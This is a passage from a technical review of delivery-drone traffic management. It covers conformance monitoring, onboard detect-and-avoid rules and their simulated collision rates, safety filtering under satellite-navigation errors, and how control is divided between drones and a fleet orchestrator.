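The orchestrator does more after a report. According to Buhnova, an authority can lower B's reputation, watch it more closely and, if the threat is serious, take some control of its operation. Buhnova recommends adjustable restrictions, which do less harm if the authority has misjudged B. For example, an orchestrator could keep B out of a busy corridor for an hour without grounding it.

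Reputation systems also attract attacks. A drone with a bad record can leave and rejoin under a new identity, or a group can spread bad reports about a healthy drone. Rival delivery companies would have a commercial reason to cast doubt on each other's drones, so the orchestrator should ask for position data with each report.

### How far the twin can be trusted

A drone can match its twin while both rely on the same wrong position. Suppose faulty satellite navigation makes B appear 50 metres farther from A than it is. B approaches until its software calculates a gap of 60 metres, when the true gap is 10 metres. B's twin uses data from the same receiver, and B broadcasts the same wrong position, so A detects no mismatch. To detect the error, A would need to measure B's position independently, for instance with a camera or radar. Conformance monitoring has the same weakness, since the position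 reports come from the drone.

Several of the twin's states seem to describe a car, including lane changing, lane keeping and three strengths of braking. Iqbal and colleagues took its contingency and collision-avoidance actions from a 2018 study of hardware failures in cars. The twin has no separate state for a low battery, lost navigation, landing or lowering a package. S6, the contingency plan, might cover some of these, but a neighbour could not tell from it whether the drone would land, hover or turn back. An operator would need to replace most of the list with modes its own drones use.

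Iqbal and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates for the scheme, and both are essential. Suppose a site has 200 flights a day, each lasting 15 minutes, and monitors check each drone once a second. That makes 180,000 checks a day, so a false alarm in one check out of 100,000 would mean almost two false alarms a day. If one flight in 1,000 strays from its plan, there would be one real alarm every five days, and about nine alarms in ten would be false. Requiring several mismatches in a row would help less than it seems, because satellite-navigation errors can last for many seconds.

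### Monitors inside the drone

Other engineers put the monitor inside the drone. Schopferer, Schitz and colleagues (2025) designed software for a cargo helicopter that carries up to 200 kilograms to wind turbines at sea (*Offshore Wind Farm Delivery with Autonomous Drones*). Monitors look for dangerous events at several levels of the aircraft and pass a summary to a mission management program, which can change the mission or start a contingency procedure.

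An onboard monitor can read internal data that neighbouring drones can't, such as a sensor's error messages, so it may catch a fault before the drone moves off course. It needs a radio link to warn other drones. Schopferer and colleagues don't claim that their design improves safety. They describe runtime assurance, in which a monitor keeps less trusted software within safe limits, as only now leaving the conceptual stage.

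ASTM (2021) has a separate standard for runtime assurance, F3269-21, which describes a design with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and recovery functions. When the monitor finds that the main software is leading the drone into danger, the switch hands control to a recovery function. This lets engineers use complex software that they cannot fully verify, as long as they can verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. For a delivery drone, the main software might be a learned route-follower and the recovery function a simple command to climb and hold.

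### Why monitoring must not stop too early

Step U5 in Iqbal and colleagues' process continues monitoring a failed drone in case it recovers, and ASTM's states partly provide for this. A drone in the nonconforming state can return to its plan. One in the contingent state cannot, but its supplier should keep updating the volumes where it may travel, and other suppliers can still request its position if it is available.

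These updates can free a great deal of airspace. When an operator loses control of a drone, it may have to reserve everywhere the drone could still reach. With 10 kilometres of range left, that is a circle of 314 square kilometres, more than two-thirds of the area that one Amazon site covers. If the drone regains control and heads for a nearby landing spot, its supplier can shrink the reservation to a narrow path, provided someone is still monitoring the flight.

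A supplier can also declare a recovery too soon. In gusty wind, a drone may re-enter its volume for a second and drift out again. If its neighbours return to their old routes after the first report that it is back inside, they may fly back into the conflict. An operator could wait for several such reports in a row before letting the neighbours return.

The most dangerous change to make too early is marking a flight as Ended, because the supplier then deletes the plan and other suppliers receive no more details. Software can make this change automatically, and if it treated a long silence as a landing, other suppliers would stop planning around a drone that was still flying. Before ending a contingent flight, the supplier should have evidence that the drone is on the ground, such as a final position report, a call from a field worker, or enough elapsed time to exhaust the battery.

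## Avoiding collisions on board

Flight plans and conformance monitoring both depend on messages between companies. A helicopter pilot may never have filed a plan, and a stray drone may reach its neighbour before anyone has found a new route. In either case, a drone has a few seconds to avoid a collision using only its own sensors and software.

### From detection to return

Detect-and-avoid systems for drones generally work through the same five steps:

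1. **Detect.** Cameras, a radar or a radio receiver pick up another aircraft, called the intruder, and estimate its position.
2. **Track.** Software joins successive detections into a track, which gives the intruder's speed and direction.
3. **Predict.** Software calculates the closest point of approach, where the two aircraft will be nearest to each other if neither changes course.
4. **Choose.** If they will pass too close, the software picks a manoeuvre.
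5. **Return.** The drone goes back to its route after the intruder has passed.

The prediction needs only the intruder's position relative to the drone, r, and its velocity relative to the drone, v. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the time to the closest point of approach is

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

where r · v is the dot product: multiply the matching components of r and v and add the results. A negative t means that the aircraft are already moving apart.

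Suppose a drone flies north at 27 metres a second. A helicopter at the same height is 800 metres ahead and 60 metres to the right, flying south at 50 metres a second and drifting west at 5. Relative to the drone, it moves south at 77 metres a second and west at 5. The dot product of its relative position and velocity is −61,900, and the square of the relative speed is 5,954, so the closest approach is 10.4 seconds away, when the helicopter will pass 8 metres to the drone's right.

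If the drone overestimates the westward drift by 2 metres a second, the same formula puts the helicopter 13 metres to the left. If the drone steered away from that predicted position, it would turn right, across the helicopter's real path.

### Two ways to dodge a crewed aircraft

Callari and colleagues at Amazon compared this way of dodging, which steers the drone directly away from the intruder's predicted position at the closest approach, with an alternative designed to cope with such errors. The alternative steers the drone away from what they call the plane of danger.

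A camera measures the direction to an intruding aircraft accurately but its distance poorly, so most of the position error lies along the line of sight. The software estimates the intruder's velocity from successive positions, so the velocity error lies mostly along the same line. For an intruder on a near-collision course, the places where it could plausibly be at the closest approach therefore cluster near a plane containing both aircraft's directions of travel. If the drone moves at right angles to this plane, it gets farther from all of those places at once.

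When two aircraft fly level on different headings, the geometric plane is horizontal, so the drone avoids the other aircraft by climbing or descending. In the example, it would no longer matter whether the helicopter would pass on the left or right. A drone with a different sensor would need a different plane. Callari and colleagues note that a Doppler radar usually measures distance and speed well but direction poorly.

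They simulated 10,000 encounters, each once with no manoeuvre and once with each rule. The simulated drone had an exact model of the flight controller of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, and its detector missed aircraft and got their positions wrong as often as the real one does. The paths of the helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and ultralights came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's statistical models of real traffic, and they built their own model for hot-air balloons. In each manoeuvre, the drone moved to the edge of a tube 30 metres in radius around its route, kept its forward speed, and started back towards the route after 20 seconds.

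| Intruder | Encounters | Collisions with no manoeuvre | Collisions steering away from the predicted position | Collisions steering away from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloon | 1,339 | 566 | 1 (0.18%) | 1 (0.18%) |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 2,679 | 118 | 22 (18.64%) | 12 (10.17%) |
| Helicopter | 4,585 | 234 | 38 (16.24%) | 16 (6.84%) |
| Ultralight | 1,397 | 62 | 20 (32.26%) | 5 (8.06%) |
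| **All** | **10,000** | **980** | **81 (8.27%)** | **34 (3.47%)** |

The percentages are risk ratios, meaning collisions with the manoeuvre divided by collisions without it. The plane rule did better against every type except balloons, where the two rules tied. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because in 56 encounters only the predicted-position rule led to a collision, while in nine only the plane rule did.

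Balloons make both rules look better in the overall figures. They caused more than half of the collisions in the runs without a manoeuvre, and they are so slow that either rule avoided nearly all of them. Without the balloons, the risk ratios rise to about 19% for the predicted-position rule and 8% for the plane rule. Callari and colleagues did not weight the aircraft types by how often a drone would meet them, so an operator should use the rows for the traffic in its own area.

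### Collisions that the manoeuvre causes

The avoidance rules caused some of the remaining collisions, which would not have happened if the drone had flown straight on. The predicted-position rule caused 48 of its 81 collisions and failed to prevent the other 33. The plane rule caused nine and failed to prevent 25. Most of the plane rule's advantage therefore comes from causing fewer collisions in encounters that were already safe.

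This matters more in real traffic than in the simulation, where almost one encounter in ten was heading for a collision. If the true share were one in a hundred, and the safe encounters were as close as the simulated ones, the plane rule's risk ratio would be about 12% and the predicted-position rule's about 56%, because there would be many more safe encounters that a manoeuvre could turn into collisions. These figures are probably too high, since real safe encounters would often be farther apart and trigger fewer alerts. But they show why an operator should count unnecessary manoeuvres as well as missed collisions.

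Which rule works better also depends on how much room the drone has to move. When Callari and colleagues kept the 30 metres to each side but allowed only 15 metres up or down, the order reversed, with a risk ratio of 8.8% for the predicted-position rule and 12.7% for the plane rule. The plane rule usually makes the drone climb or descend, so it lost half its movement in most encounters, while the predicted-position rule spreads manoeuvres more evenly in all directions. The researchers suggest choosing a direction according to how far the drone can move that way.

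Delivery fleets may well have little room to manoeuvre vertically. If an operator stacked its routes 11.8 metres apart, the vertical minimum in the BUBBLES trial, a drone that climbed or descended 30 metres would pass through at least two other levels. An operator who wants to use the plane rule has to keep those levels clear or accept a less effective avoidance manoeuvre.

Both rules also ignore how the dodge itself changes when and where the aircraft come closest. This simplification relies on the intruder being unaware of the drone and continuing in a roughly straight line at a nearly constant speed. The drone does not revise its dodge once it has begun, because Callari and colleagues see limited benefit in doing so with only seconds left.

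### When satellite navigation is wrong

Amazon's drone observes the intruder with its own sensors. During tactical separation, an earlier stage, drones often rely on the satellite navigation positions that their neighbours broadcast. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei tested what happens when these positions are wrong and how software might compensate.

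In one simulation, a neural network trained by trial and error controlled each drone's speed. Once a second, it slowed the drone by 2.57 metres a second, sped it up by the same amount or held its speed. About 65 drones flew in each run, on crossing and merging routes about 10 kilometres long. The network had trained with accurate positions and rarely let two drones come within 100 metres, the study's threshold for a near mid-air collision.

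The researchers then corrupted the position and speed data as an attacker would, making drones appear farther apart and closing more slowly than they were. At full strength, the position error reached 60 metres in each direction and the speed error 2 metres a second. They assumed headings stayed correct.

They compared two remedies that both start by estimating the worst case, which is the most dangerous arrangement of drones consistent with the reports. One gives this worst case to the policy as input and leaves the decision to the policy. The other checks the policy's decision against a safety rule and overrides it if it breaks the rule.

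The safety rule uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive when a situation is safe and falls towards zero as danger approaches. For two drones with relative position r and relative velocity v, it is

h = |r|² − D² + α (r · v)

where D is the 100-metre minimum and α is a weight in seconds. The first two terms measure how much distance is left, and the last lowers h when the drones are closing. At each one-second step, h may not fall by more than a fifth of its value.

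Suppose drone A is 200 metres behind drone B on the same route and closing at 15 metres a second. With α at 5 seconds, h = 40,000 − 10,000 − 15,000 = 15,000, so h must be at least 12,000 one second later.

| A's choice | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap after one second (m) | h after one second | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 17.57 | 182 | about 7,300 | No |
| Hold speed | 15 | 185 | 10,350 | No |
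| Slow down | 12.43 | 188 | about 13,500 | Yes |

If the policy chose to hold its speed, the rule would override it and slow A down.

In the tests, correcting the input improved safety far more than overriding the policy, which made almost no difference. The table gives near mid-air collisions per 100 runs when the software assumed errors of up to 70% of full strength.

| Strength of the errors | Original input | Worst-case input |
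|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| 25% | 19 | 2 |
| 50% | 31 | 1 |
| 75% | 23 | 1 |
| 100% | 67 | 8 |

Across all the error levels tested, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, which Zongo and Wei report as a 90% cut. The average closest pass widened from 250 to 375 metres.

They attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The barrier rule checks the next second using the current distance and closing speed. The policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, sometimes among several drones. In the example, A might hold its speed because B is about to turn off, or because a third drone is coming up behind. The override would interrupt such a sequence halfway. Corrected input keeps the sequence intact and starts it earlier. With errors of up to 42 metres for each drone, the policy could treat the 200-metre gap as only 116 metres.

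The results with α support this explanation. Raising α made the rule react to fast-closing drones at greater distances, and the override then interfered more often and performed worse. With α at 20 seconds, the override was less safe than no protection. The corrected input gave similar results at every setting of α.

When navigation had no errors, near mid-air collisions rose from two to eight in 100 runs with corrected input, because the policy was reacting to dangers that did not exist. Numbers that small could partly reflect chance, but the researchers found the same problem when they assumed the largest possible errors. They suggest assuming 40–50% of full strength in suburbs and 70–100% among tall buildings. Corrected input also makes drones slow down more often, which could delay deliveries, but the study does not measure the delay.

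A regulator might still prefer the barrier rule, since engineers can prove properties of a formula more easily than those of a neural network. But the proof depends on conditions that a fleet may not meet. The calculation changes only A's speed, so the guarantee can fail if B brakes in the same second. The study also tested a hand-written rule added to an already trained policy that had only three possible actions. Other researchers have trained the barrier and the policy together, which Zongo and Wei regard as more promising.

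### Drones that broadcast what they intend to do

A drone would have less to predict if its neighbour signalled that it was about to brake. Remote ID transmits a drone's position and velocity but not its intended manoeuvres. The radio system Sabet built also shares this information, using two kinds of message.

Every drone sends a beacon ten times a second. It contains the drone's identity, the time, its position and speed, and what it intends to do in the next few seconds. The beacon also includes how reliable the drone's navigation is, how well the drone can track nearby aircraft, and how much freedom it has to manoeuvre. Neighbours can use the beacons to keep following an aircraft that their own sensors have lost.

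Drones send the other kind of message only when they need to agree on something, such as which of them will land first. One drone proposes an action, and another can commit to it. Either can abort if conditions change, and a final message clears the agreement when the manoeuvre is over.

Lost messages should not leave a drone relying on an agreement that does not exist. If nobody answers a proposal, the drone goes back to beacons and its own estimates. If a commitment gets lost, the intended receiver does not assume its neighbour has agreed. Commitments also expire quickly. As information gets older, the drone allows for more uncertainty and prepares to use its last-resort avoidance.

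Sabet flew six drones carrying the radios and used these flights as the basis for larger simulations.

| Drones per square kilometre | Share of messages received |
|---|---|
| 50 | 82–85% |
| 100 | 71–75% |
| 150 | 55–60% |
| 250 | about 31% |

Drones can tolerate lost beacons more easily than lost agreements. At the highest density, a drone would miss all ten of a neighbour's beacons in a given second only about 2% of the time if losses were independent, while a commitment sent once would fail to arrive 69% of the time. Real losses are less independent, since a building that blocks one message will probably block the next.

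Late messages were a problem even in lighter traffic. Sabet treats a message as useless for control after 250 milliseconds. When the simulated radio link was badly degraded, about 76% of messages missed that deadline at 50 drones per square kilometre, and about 91% missed it at 150.

These densities are far above those of today's fleets. If an Amazon site makes 200 flights of 15 minutes over a ten-hour day, about five drones are in the air at any moment over some 450 square kilometres. Even around a busy dock, a density of 50 drones per square kilometre would require about 40 drones within 500 metres of the dock. The lower rows of the table therefore matter mainly for the dense urban traffic that some companies hope for.

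Some of the most practical benefits of messaging were at docks. In a simulation with frequent landing delays at 50 drones per square kilometre, messaging cut the number of aborted approaches from 29 to three and the longest queue from 17 drones to four, compared with planning alone. The closest pass widened from 0.65 metres to 12.9, which is still less than a third of the 40-metre minimum that Iqbal and colleagues use. At 150 drones per square kilometre, some drones still passed within a metre of each other.

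Messaging did not always let more drones through, either. At 150 drones per square kilometre with a badly degraded link, drones that used messaging completed 507 flights an hour, compared with 840 for drones that relied on planning alone. Planning alone held drones for more than two minutes on average. The messaging drones kept moving, but used their last-resort avoidance 717 times.

Attackers can also use a shared protocol to steer drones, for example by sending a false promise to give way. In one simulated test, drones rejected all of about 167,000 forged messages when authentication was on, but accepted almost 164,000 when it was off. Operators should build authentication into the avoidance system from the start.

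### When both drones dodge

The intruders in Amazon's work never try to avoid the drone. But when two delivery drones meet, both may try to avoid each other, and a rule that works well when one drone uses it can fail when both do.

Amazon designed its plane rule for crewed aircraft, and one reason not to reuse it between drones without changes is that both drones could move the same way. When the predicted height difference is less than a metre, the drone cannot reliably tell whether the intruder is above or below it, so the rule sends it down. Two drones meeting head-on at the same height would both descend and remain on a collision course. If one was clearly higher, it would climb and the other would descend, but an error in either drone's estimate of the height difference could still send them the same way.

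*A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) reports that, in simulations of crewed-aircraft systems, two aircraft that both dodge without coordinating are more likely to collide than a pair in which only one dodges. A second system helps a great deal when the two coordinate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* estimates that TCAS, the system that airliners carry, cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about eight when one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 when both have it and their pilots follow its advice.

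When two aircraft coordinate through TCAS or its successor, ACAS X, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a restriction, such as "Do Not Climb". The other can then choose any manoeuvre that the restriction allows.

Vertical coordination is simple because one aircraft should always go up and the other down. Turns are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to their right. If one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less clear, so the version of ACAS X for large drones looks up the correct message in a separate table.

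ACAS sXu, the small-drone version of ACAS X, chooses manoeuvres from a table calculated in advance, like the rest of the ACAS X family. Engineers divide possible encounters into many states, described by quantities such as relative height, speeds and time remaining. Working backwards from the moment of collision, a computer calculates the expected penalty for each manoeuvre in each state. A collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing an alert or reversing an earlier instruction carries a small one. In flight, the software weights the penalties for the likely states by their probability and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

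When the intruder is almost level with the drone and still some distance away, this can lead the software to wait until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. Under Amazon's rule, the drone acts immediately because it gets only one attempt.

ACAS X can also use the table to deal with several intruders. Kuru, Pinder and colleagues (2023) warn in *Toward collision-free trajectory for autonomous and pilot-controlled unmanned aerial vehicles* that dodging one aircraft can put a drone in the path of another. For each manoeuvre, ACAS X finds the lowest score against any intruder, then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest score is highest. Suppose turning left scores 0.9 against one drone and 0.2 against a second, while turning right scores 0.5 and 0.6. The lowest scores are 0.2 for left and 0.5 for right, so the drone turns right.

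Small drones differ from the aircraft that shaped this approach. MITRE's *RD 100 Award winners* describes drones ranging from rotorcraft a few inches wide that can turn almost on the spot to craft that manoeuvre more like passenger jets. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) notes that existing systems offer relatively simple manoeuvres, while small drones in dense airspace need a finer choice of manoeuvres.

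RTCA, an American aviation standards body, publishes the ACAS sXu standard as DO-396. The designers finished it in 2022, and the software can run on the drone or as a remote service, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Lincoln Labs’ airborne collision avoidance system wins research award*. A remote service would save weight but would stop working if the radio link failed. The standard therefore requires designers who put parts of the system on the ground to handle lost connections.

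Riedel describes DO-396 as the first standard to suggest collision avoidance between small drones. It makes a small drone responsible for avoiding crewed aircraft and larger drones. It also forbids small drones to carry a transponder, so they cannot use the radio channel on which airliners coordinate. Avoiding other small drones is optional, and the standard only outlines how they might coordinate. Two companies could therefore both install ACAS sXu and still have no common way to agree on which way each drone should turn.

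One alternative is implicit coordination, in which every drone follows a rule that produces compatible manoeuvres without any messages. *Implicitly Coordinated Detect and Avoid Capability for Safe Autonomous Operation* (Balachandran, Muñoz and Consiglio) gives cost as a reason for using it, because explicit coordination needs reliable radio links between drones and a standard protocol. A simple example of such a rule is "always turn right when head-on". This rule depends on both drones recognising the encounter as head-on, and position errors can make it look like a crossing to one of them.

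Explicit coordination between small drones has had some testing. *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*, by Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues, describes an FAA-funded project that included six days of flight tests in Virginia, in which drones detected one another through Remote ID broadcasts. The encounters included four drones meeting head-on at the same height and speed, with ACAS sXu coordinating the manoeuvres. The team believes it was the first to show that avoidance based on Remote ID is feasible.

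They also list problems that a fleet operator would face. ACAS sXu was sensitive to interruptions in the incoming data and hard to configure, and the performance of commercial Remote ID transmitters varied. Interruptions are especially dangerous because detection starts so late. One case in their simulations used a detection range of 656 feet (200 metres), which two drones flying head-on at 60 miles an hour each would close in less than four seconds. At one report a second, losing two consecutive reports would use up about half of that time.

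No one has yet agreed how well such a system must perform. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) sets thresholds only for encounters with crewed aircraft. For collisions between drones, it defines what to measure and leaves the thresholds to future work. An operator can therefore calculate a risk ratio for encounters between its own drones, but has no standard threshold to compare it with.

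## Deciding what the drone controls and what the orchestrator controls

When a drone dodges, it departs from the plan that its orchestrator and neighbouring drones rely on, and the orchestrator may undo the dodge by rerouting the drone a second later. The operator has to decide before take-off whether the drone or the orchestrator has control in each situation. Iqbal and colleagues allow for both on-board self-adaptation and outside control, but do not specify when one should give way to the other.

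### From central command to full autonomy

The orchestrator could decide every movement, with the drone only reporting and following instructions, or the drone could decide everything from what it can sense. Software engineers have studied arrangements between these extremes for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour when something fails or their surroundings change. They split adaptation into four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. If wind pushes a drone off course, monitoring collects its positions, analysis predicts a conflict, planning chooses a new route, and execution flies it.

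*On Patterns for Decentralized Control in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues, 2012) describes five patterns for sharing these functions among several controllers. The paper is about software in general, and the examples below apply its patterns to delivery drones.

| Pattern | Who does what | Example in a delivery fleet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master/slave | Local units monitor and execute; one centre analyses and plans | One company's orchestrator steers all its drones | The centre can become a bottleneck, and its failure stops everything |
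| Regional planning | Each region has its own planner, and the planners consult each other | Service suppliers compare flight plans | The regions do not coordinate while carrying out the plans |
| Hierarchical control | Every level runs all four functions, and lower levels work faster | The orchestrator plans over minutes, and the drone avoids collisions in seconds | The levels can give conflicting commands |
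| Coordinated control | Equals consult each other on all four functions | Drones agree by radio which will give way | Reaching agreement can take too long |
| Information sharing | Equals share what they observe, then decide alone | Drones broadcast their positions and dodge independently | Separate decisions can conflict, sometimes endlessly |

A real fleet combines several of these. The shared American network uses regional planning and has the weakness listed in the table. Suppliers can agree on reserved volumes before take-off, but the network does not help two companies' drones coordinate how they dodge. *Hierarchical Low-Altitude Wireless Network Empowered Air Traffic Management* (2025) proposes a hierarchy for this kind of traffic. Each aircraft adjusts its own heading, speed and height at the bottom, the middle levels handle local coordination and corridor changes, and a global planner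 sets routes at the top.

Weyns and colleagues also distinguish who decides from where the software runs. For example, the avoidance system ACAS sXu still makes a separate decision for each drone when it runs on a remote server, so running it there doesn't make it a central planner.

### How much time each controller needs

A simple way to choose between the drone and the orchestrator is to compare the time left before a collision with the time the orchestrator needs to respond. Two drones closing at 40 metres a second will meet in 25 seconds if they are a kilometre apart, and in 12.5 seconds if they are 500 metres apart. An orchestrator that takes 30 seconds to check a new plan, the longest time in the Lincoln Laboratory simulation, can't resolve either conflict.

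The orchestrator has less time than that, because the drones must begin to brake or turn before they meet. In the earlier head-on example, they had to react by the time they were 240 metres apart. This leaves the orchestrator 19 seconds if the conflict appears at one kilometre, and 6.5 seconds if it appears at 500 metres.

The orchestrator should lead only if it can detect the conflict, choose a response and deliver it before the drones reach the distance at which they must react. Otherwise, the drone should lead. The table applies this rule at a closing speed of 40 metres a second and allows 5 seconds for the drone to receive and confirm a command. The other times are illustrative, except for the 30-second check.

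| What the orchestrator has to do | Time needed | Smallest distance at which it can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a new route through a busy shared network | 30 s + 5 s | 1,640 m |
| Choose a new route within its own fleet | 5 s + 5 s | 640 m |
| Trigger a response already stored on the drone | 5 s | 440 m |

If each drone is flying at 60 miles an hour, they would have to be about 2.2 kilometres apart for the first option to work. The drone will almost always have to resolve conflicts with crewed aircraft that have no radio beacon, because a small drone detects these aircraft reliably only within a kilometre.

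The operator should use the orchestrator's slowest response times, since an average hides the cases in which the answer comes too late. The drone should also act when it reaches the reaction distance, even if the orchestrator has promised a new route. Otherwise each may wait for the other, which is the gap in authority that Kopeikin's method is meant to find. Commands also need an expiry time, because an instruction to move right that was sensible ten seconds ago may be dangerous now.

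### Who acts first in five kinds of trouble

This table extends the rule to four reasons besides conflicts for leaving a plan, and adds the conditions for handing control back.

| Event | Who acts first | Who must know | When normal control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with another drone | The orchestrator if it has time, otherwise the drone | The orchestrator and nearby operators | The drones are clear of each other, and each has accepted a checked route |
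| Lost radio link | The drone, using a fallback stored before take-off | Nearby operators, whom the orchestrator warns when reports stop | The link has held for a set time, and drone and orchestrator confirm that they have the same plan |
| Bad navigation | Whichever notices first: the drone turns to other sensors and adds distance, or the orchestrator moves its neighbours away | Every neighbour that uses its broadcast position | An independent measurement agrees with the drone's own position |
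| Low battery | The orchestrator, which picks a dock; at a fixed reserve, the drone goes to a stored landing site | The dock, field workers and nearby operators | The drone has landed and recharged |
| Closed airspace | The orchestrator, which reroutes the flight; the drone refuses to cross a boundary it has stored | Every drone in or near the area, and the authority if one is inside | The authority reopens the area, and the orchestrator issues a new plan |

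After losing its link, the drone must do what the orchestrator expects. If it turns back while the orchestrator clears the route ahead, it may meet traffic even though both followed a reasonable procedure. The operator should therefore store one fallback on the drone for each part of the route and give the orchestrator the same list.

Bad navigation is the hardest case because the drone may not know that its position is wrong. Sabet simulated attackers feeding drones false positions and counted false clearances, in which the system wrongly concluded that there was no conflict. At 200 drones per square kilometre, there were about 16,000 false clearances with planning alone and about 44,600 when drones also made their own decisions without exchanging messages. The extra authority made the problem worse because the drones acted quickly on bad data. Authenticated messages and more cautious treatment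 of doubtful positions reduced false clearances, but also made the drones much more conservative in dense traffic.

When an authority closes airspace, the delay in notifying drones matters most. In Sabet's simulations this delay ranged from 2 to 24 seconds, and a drone flying at 27 metres a second covers about 650 metres in 24 seconds. Drones that coordinated with their neighbours reacted 3.4 seconds sooner on average than drones that relied on the planning network. At 50 drones per square kilometre, the coordinating drones completed 1,960 to 2,660 flights an hour, against 1,060 to 1,290 under planning alone. An operator could therefore let drones pass closure notices to each other, provided each drone can verify that the notice came from the authority.

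Sabet did not simulate a low battery, so that row is based on reasoning. A drone with five minutes of charge at 27 metres a second can fly about eight kilometres in still air. That gives an orchestrator that knows which docks are free plenty of time to send it to one, and the drone needs to take over only if the orchestrator doesn't respond.

### When the orchestrator and the drone disagree

Conflicting instructions from two sources contributed to a midair collision in crewed aviation. On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to the German accident investigation bureau BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft carried TCAS, an onboard collision avoidance system.

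Learmount's report for FlightGlobal describes the sequence of events, based on the flight recorders and radio tapes. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so within seven seconds. As they descended, their onboard system issued an order to climb. They kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated the instruction to descend, which may have reinforced their decision. They also ignored a later onboard order to climb faster. Meanwhile, the 757's crew had received an onboard order to descend. They obeyed at once and told the controller, so both aircraft were descending.

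The onboard systems had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have moved the aircraft apart if both crews had complied. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, investigators found that the international rules on responding to onboard advisories were ambiguous about what the Tupolev's crew should have done, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, over its controller training and safety management.

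Pilots now follow the onboard advisory when it conflicts with the controller. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that crews trained in the United States already did this and that the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees.

A delivery fleet can build the same order of precedence into its software. Once a drone begins a last-resort manoeuvre, it should reject commands to change course until it is clear, and automatically notify the orchestrator that it has taken over. The orchestrator should then withdraw any command it has sent and stop planning as though the drone were on its route. The 757's crew reported their descent but the aircraft still collided, so a fleet should not rely on such a notice arriving in time to prevent a collision.

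The orchestrator may know about a crane or a closed area that the drone cannot detect. It should send the drone those limits before the flight, or well before a conflict, so that the drone can choose a manoeuvre within them. Correcting the drone in the middle of an avoidance manoeuvre would recreate the situation at Überlingen, where an air traffic controller's instruction contradicted an aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance system.

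But letting the onboard system override the orchestrator works only if the two aircraft choose compatible manoeuvres, which the ACAS sXu standard does not ensure between small drones. Companies that fly over the same suburb need to agree on how their drones will avoid one another before they give onboard software that authority.

### How one dodge leads to another

When one drone turns to avoid another, it can also come into conflict with a third. *Comparing the Performance of Traffic Coordination Methods for Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Romani de Oliveira, Pinto Neto and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a simulation with four aircraft. The first turned right to avoid the second, which put it in conflict with the third. The third turned left, and later came into conflict with the fourth. Eventually all four were avoiding another aircraft, and the first took 672 seconds to reach its destination.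 With a central plan for the same four flights, the longest took 447 seconds.

Sometimes the chain did not end. Two aircraft might fly side by side away from their destinations because neither could turn back without creating a new conflict, while others circled. The researchers stopped each run after 1,000 seconds, but a real drone caught this way would run out of charge. Weyns and colleagues describe this danger in systems whose parts share information but decide separately, because each part keeps adapting to the others.

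Limiting how far each drone can dodge helps to contain a chain of avoidance manoeuvres. If every drone obeyed the 30-metre limit in Amazon's main simulations, two drones on parallel routes 100 metres apart could dodge towards each other and still be 40 metres apart, the minimum separation in Iqbal and colleagues' example. Spacing the routes another 20 metres apart would allow for position errors. If the routes were 60 metres apart, the same dodges could cause a collision.

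The orchestrator has to set the limit when it lays out the routes, because no drone can calculate from its own position how much space the whole fleet needs.

### What simulations have found

Romani de Oliveira and colleagues at Boeing compared three ways of dividing control in simulation. Fixed-wing aircraft all flew at the same height and at 86 knots (44 metres a second), over a grid of hexagonal cells with centres four kilometres apart. The aircraft had to stay at least 4,000 feet (about 1,220 metres) apart.

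In strategic allocation, a central program assigned cells before the flights so that no two aircraft occupied the same cell at once. In onboard avoidance, each aircraft flew straight towards its destination and turned when its software predicted a conflict. In collaborative allocation, aircraft negotiated with their neighbours for the next cell using an agreed order of priority. The researchers used collaborative allocation for recovery. Three aircraft began on a central plan, and a fourth that was not in the plan arrived 30 seconds later.

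| Method | Traffic patterns simulated | Patterns with a breach of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic allocation, no disturbance | 122,415 | 0 |
| Onboard avoidance, protecting 1,220 m | 122,415 | Too many for the researchers to accept |
| Onboard avoidance, protecting 1,852 m | 122,415 | 4 (0.003%) |
| Collaborative recovery after an unplanned arrival | 373,680 | 0 |

Increasing the protected distance by about half nearly eliminated breaches under onboard avoidance. The four remaining breaches all came from long chains of manoeuvres. But aircraft still left the simulated airspace or failed to arrive in time, and the same problems appeared when the researchers used onboard avoidance to recover from an unplanned arrival.

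The zeros should be read with some caution. The central plan faced no wind, delay or stray aircraft. In the recovery runs, the newcomer cooperated and waited outside if another aircraft held its first cell. The researchers excluded uncooperative newcomers after early runs with them gave worse results. A rogue hobbyist's drone would not wait, so the test gives little evidence about the emergency in which a fleet most needs to recover.

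Later work is more favourable to onboard control. *Metropolis II*, by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, simulated 1,660 to 8,290 drones over Vienna, with wind and up to 100 rogue aircraft in the air at once. It compared central planning alone, onboard changes of speed and height alone, and a hybrid of the two. The minimum separation was 32 metres horizontally and 25 feet vertically.

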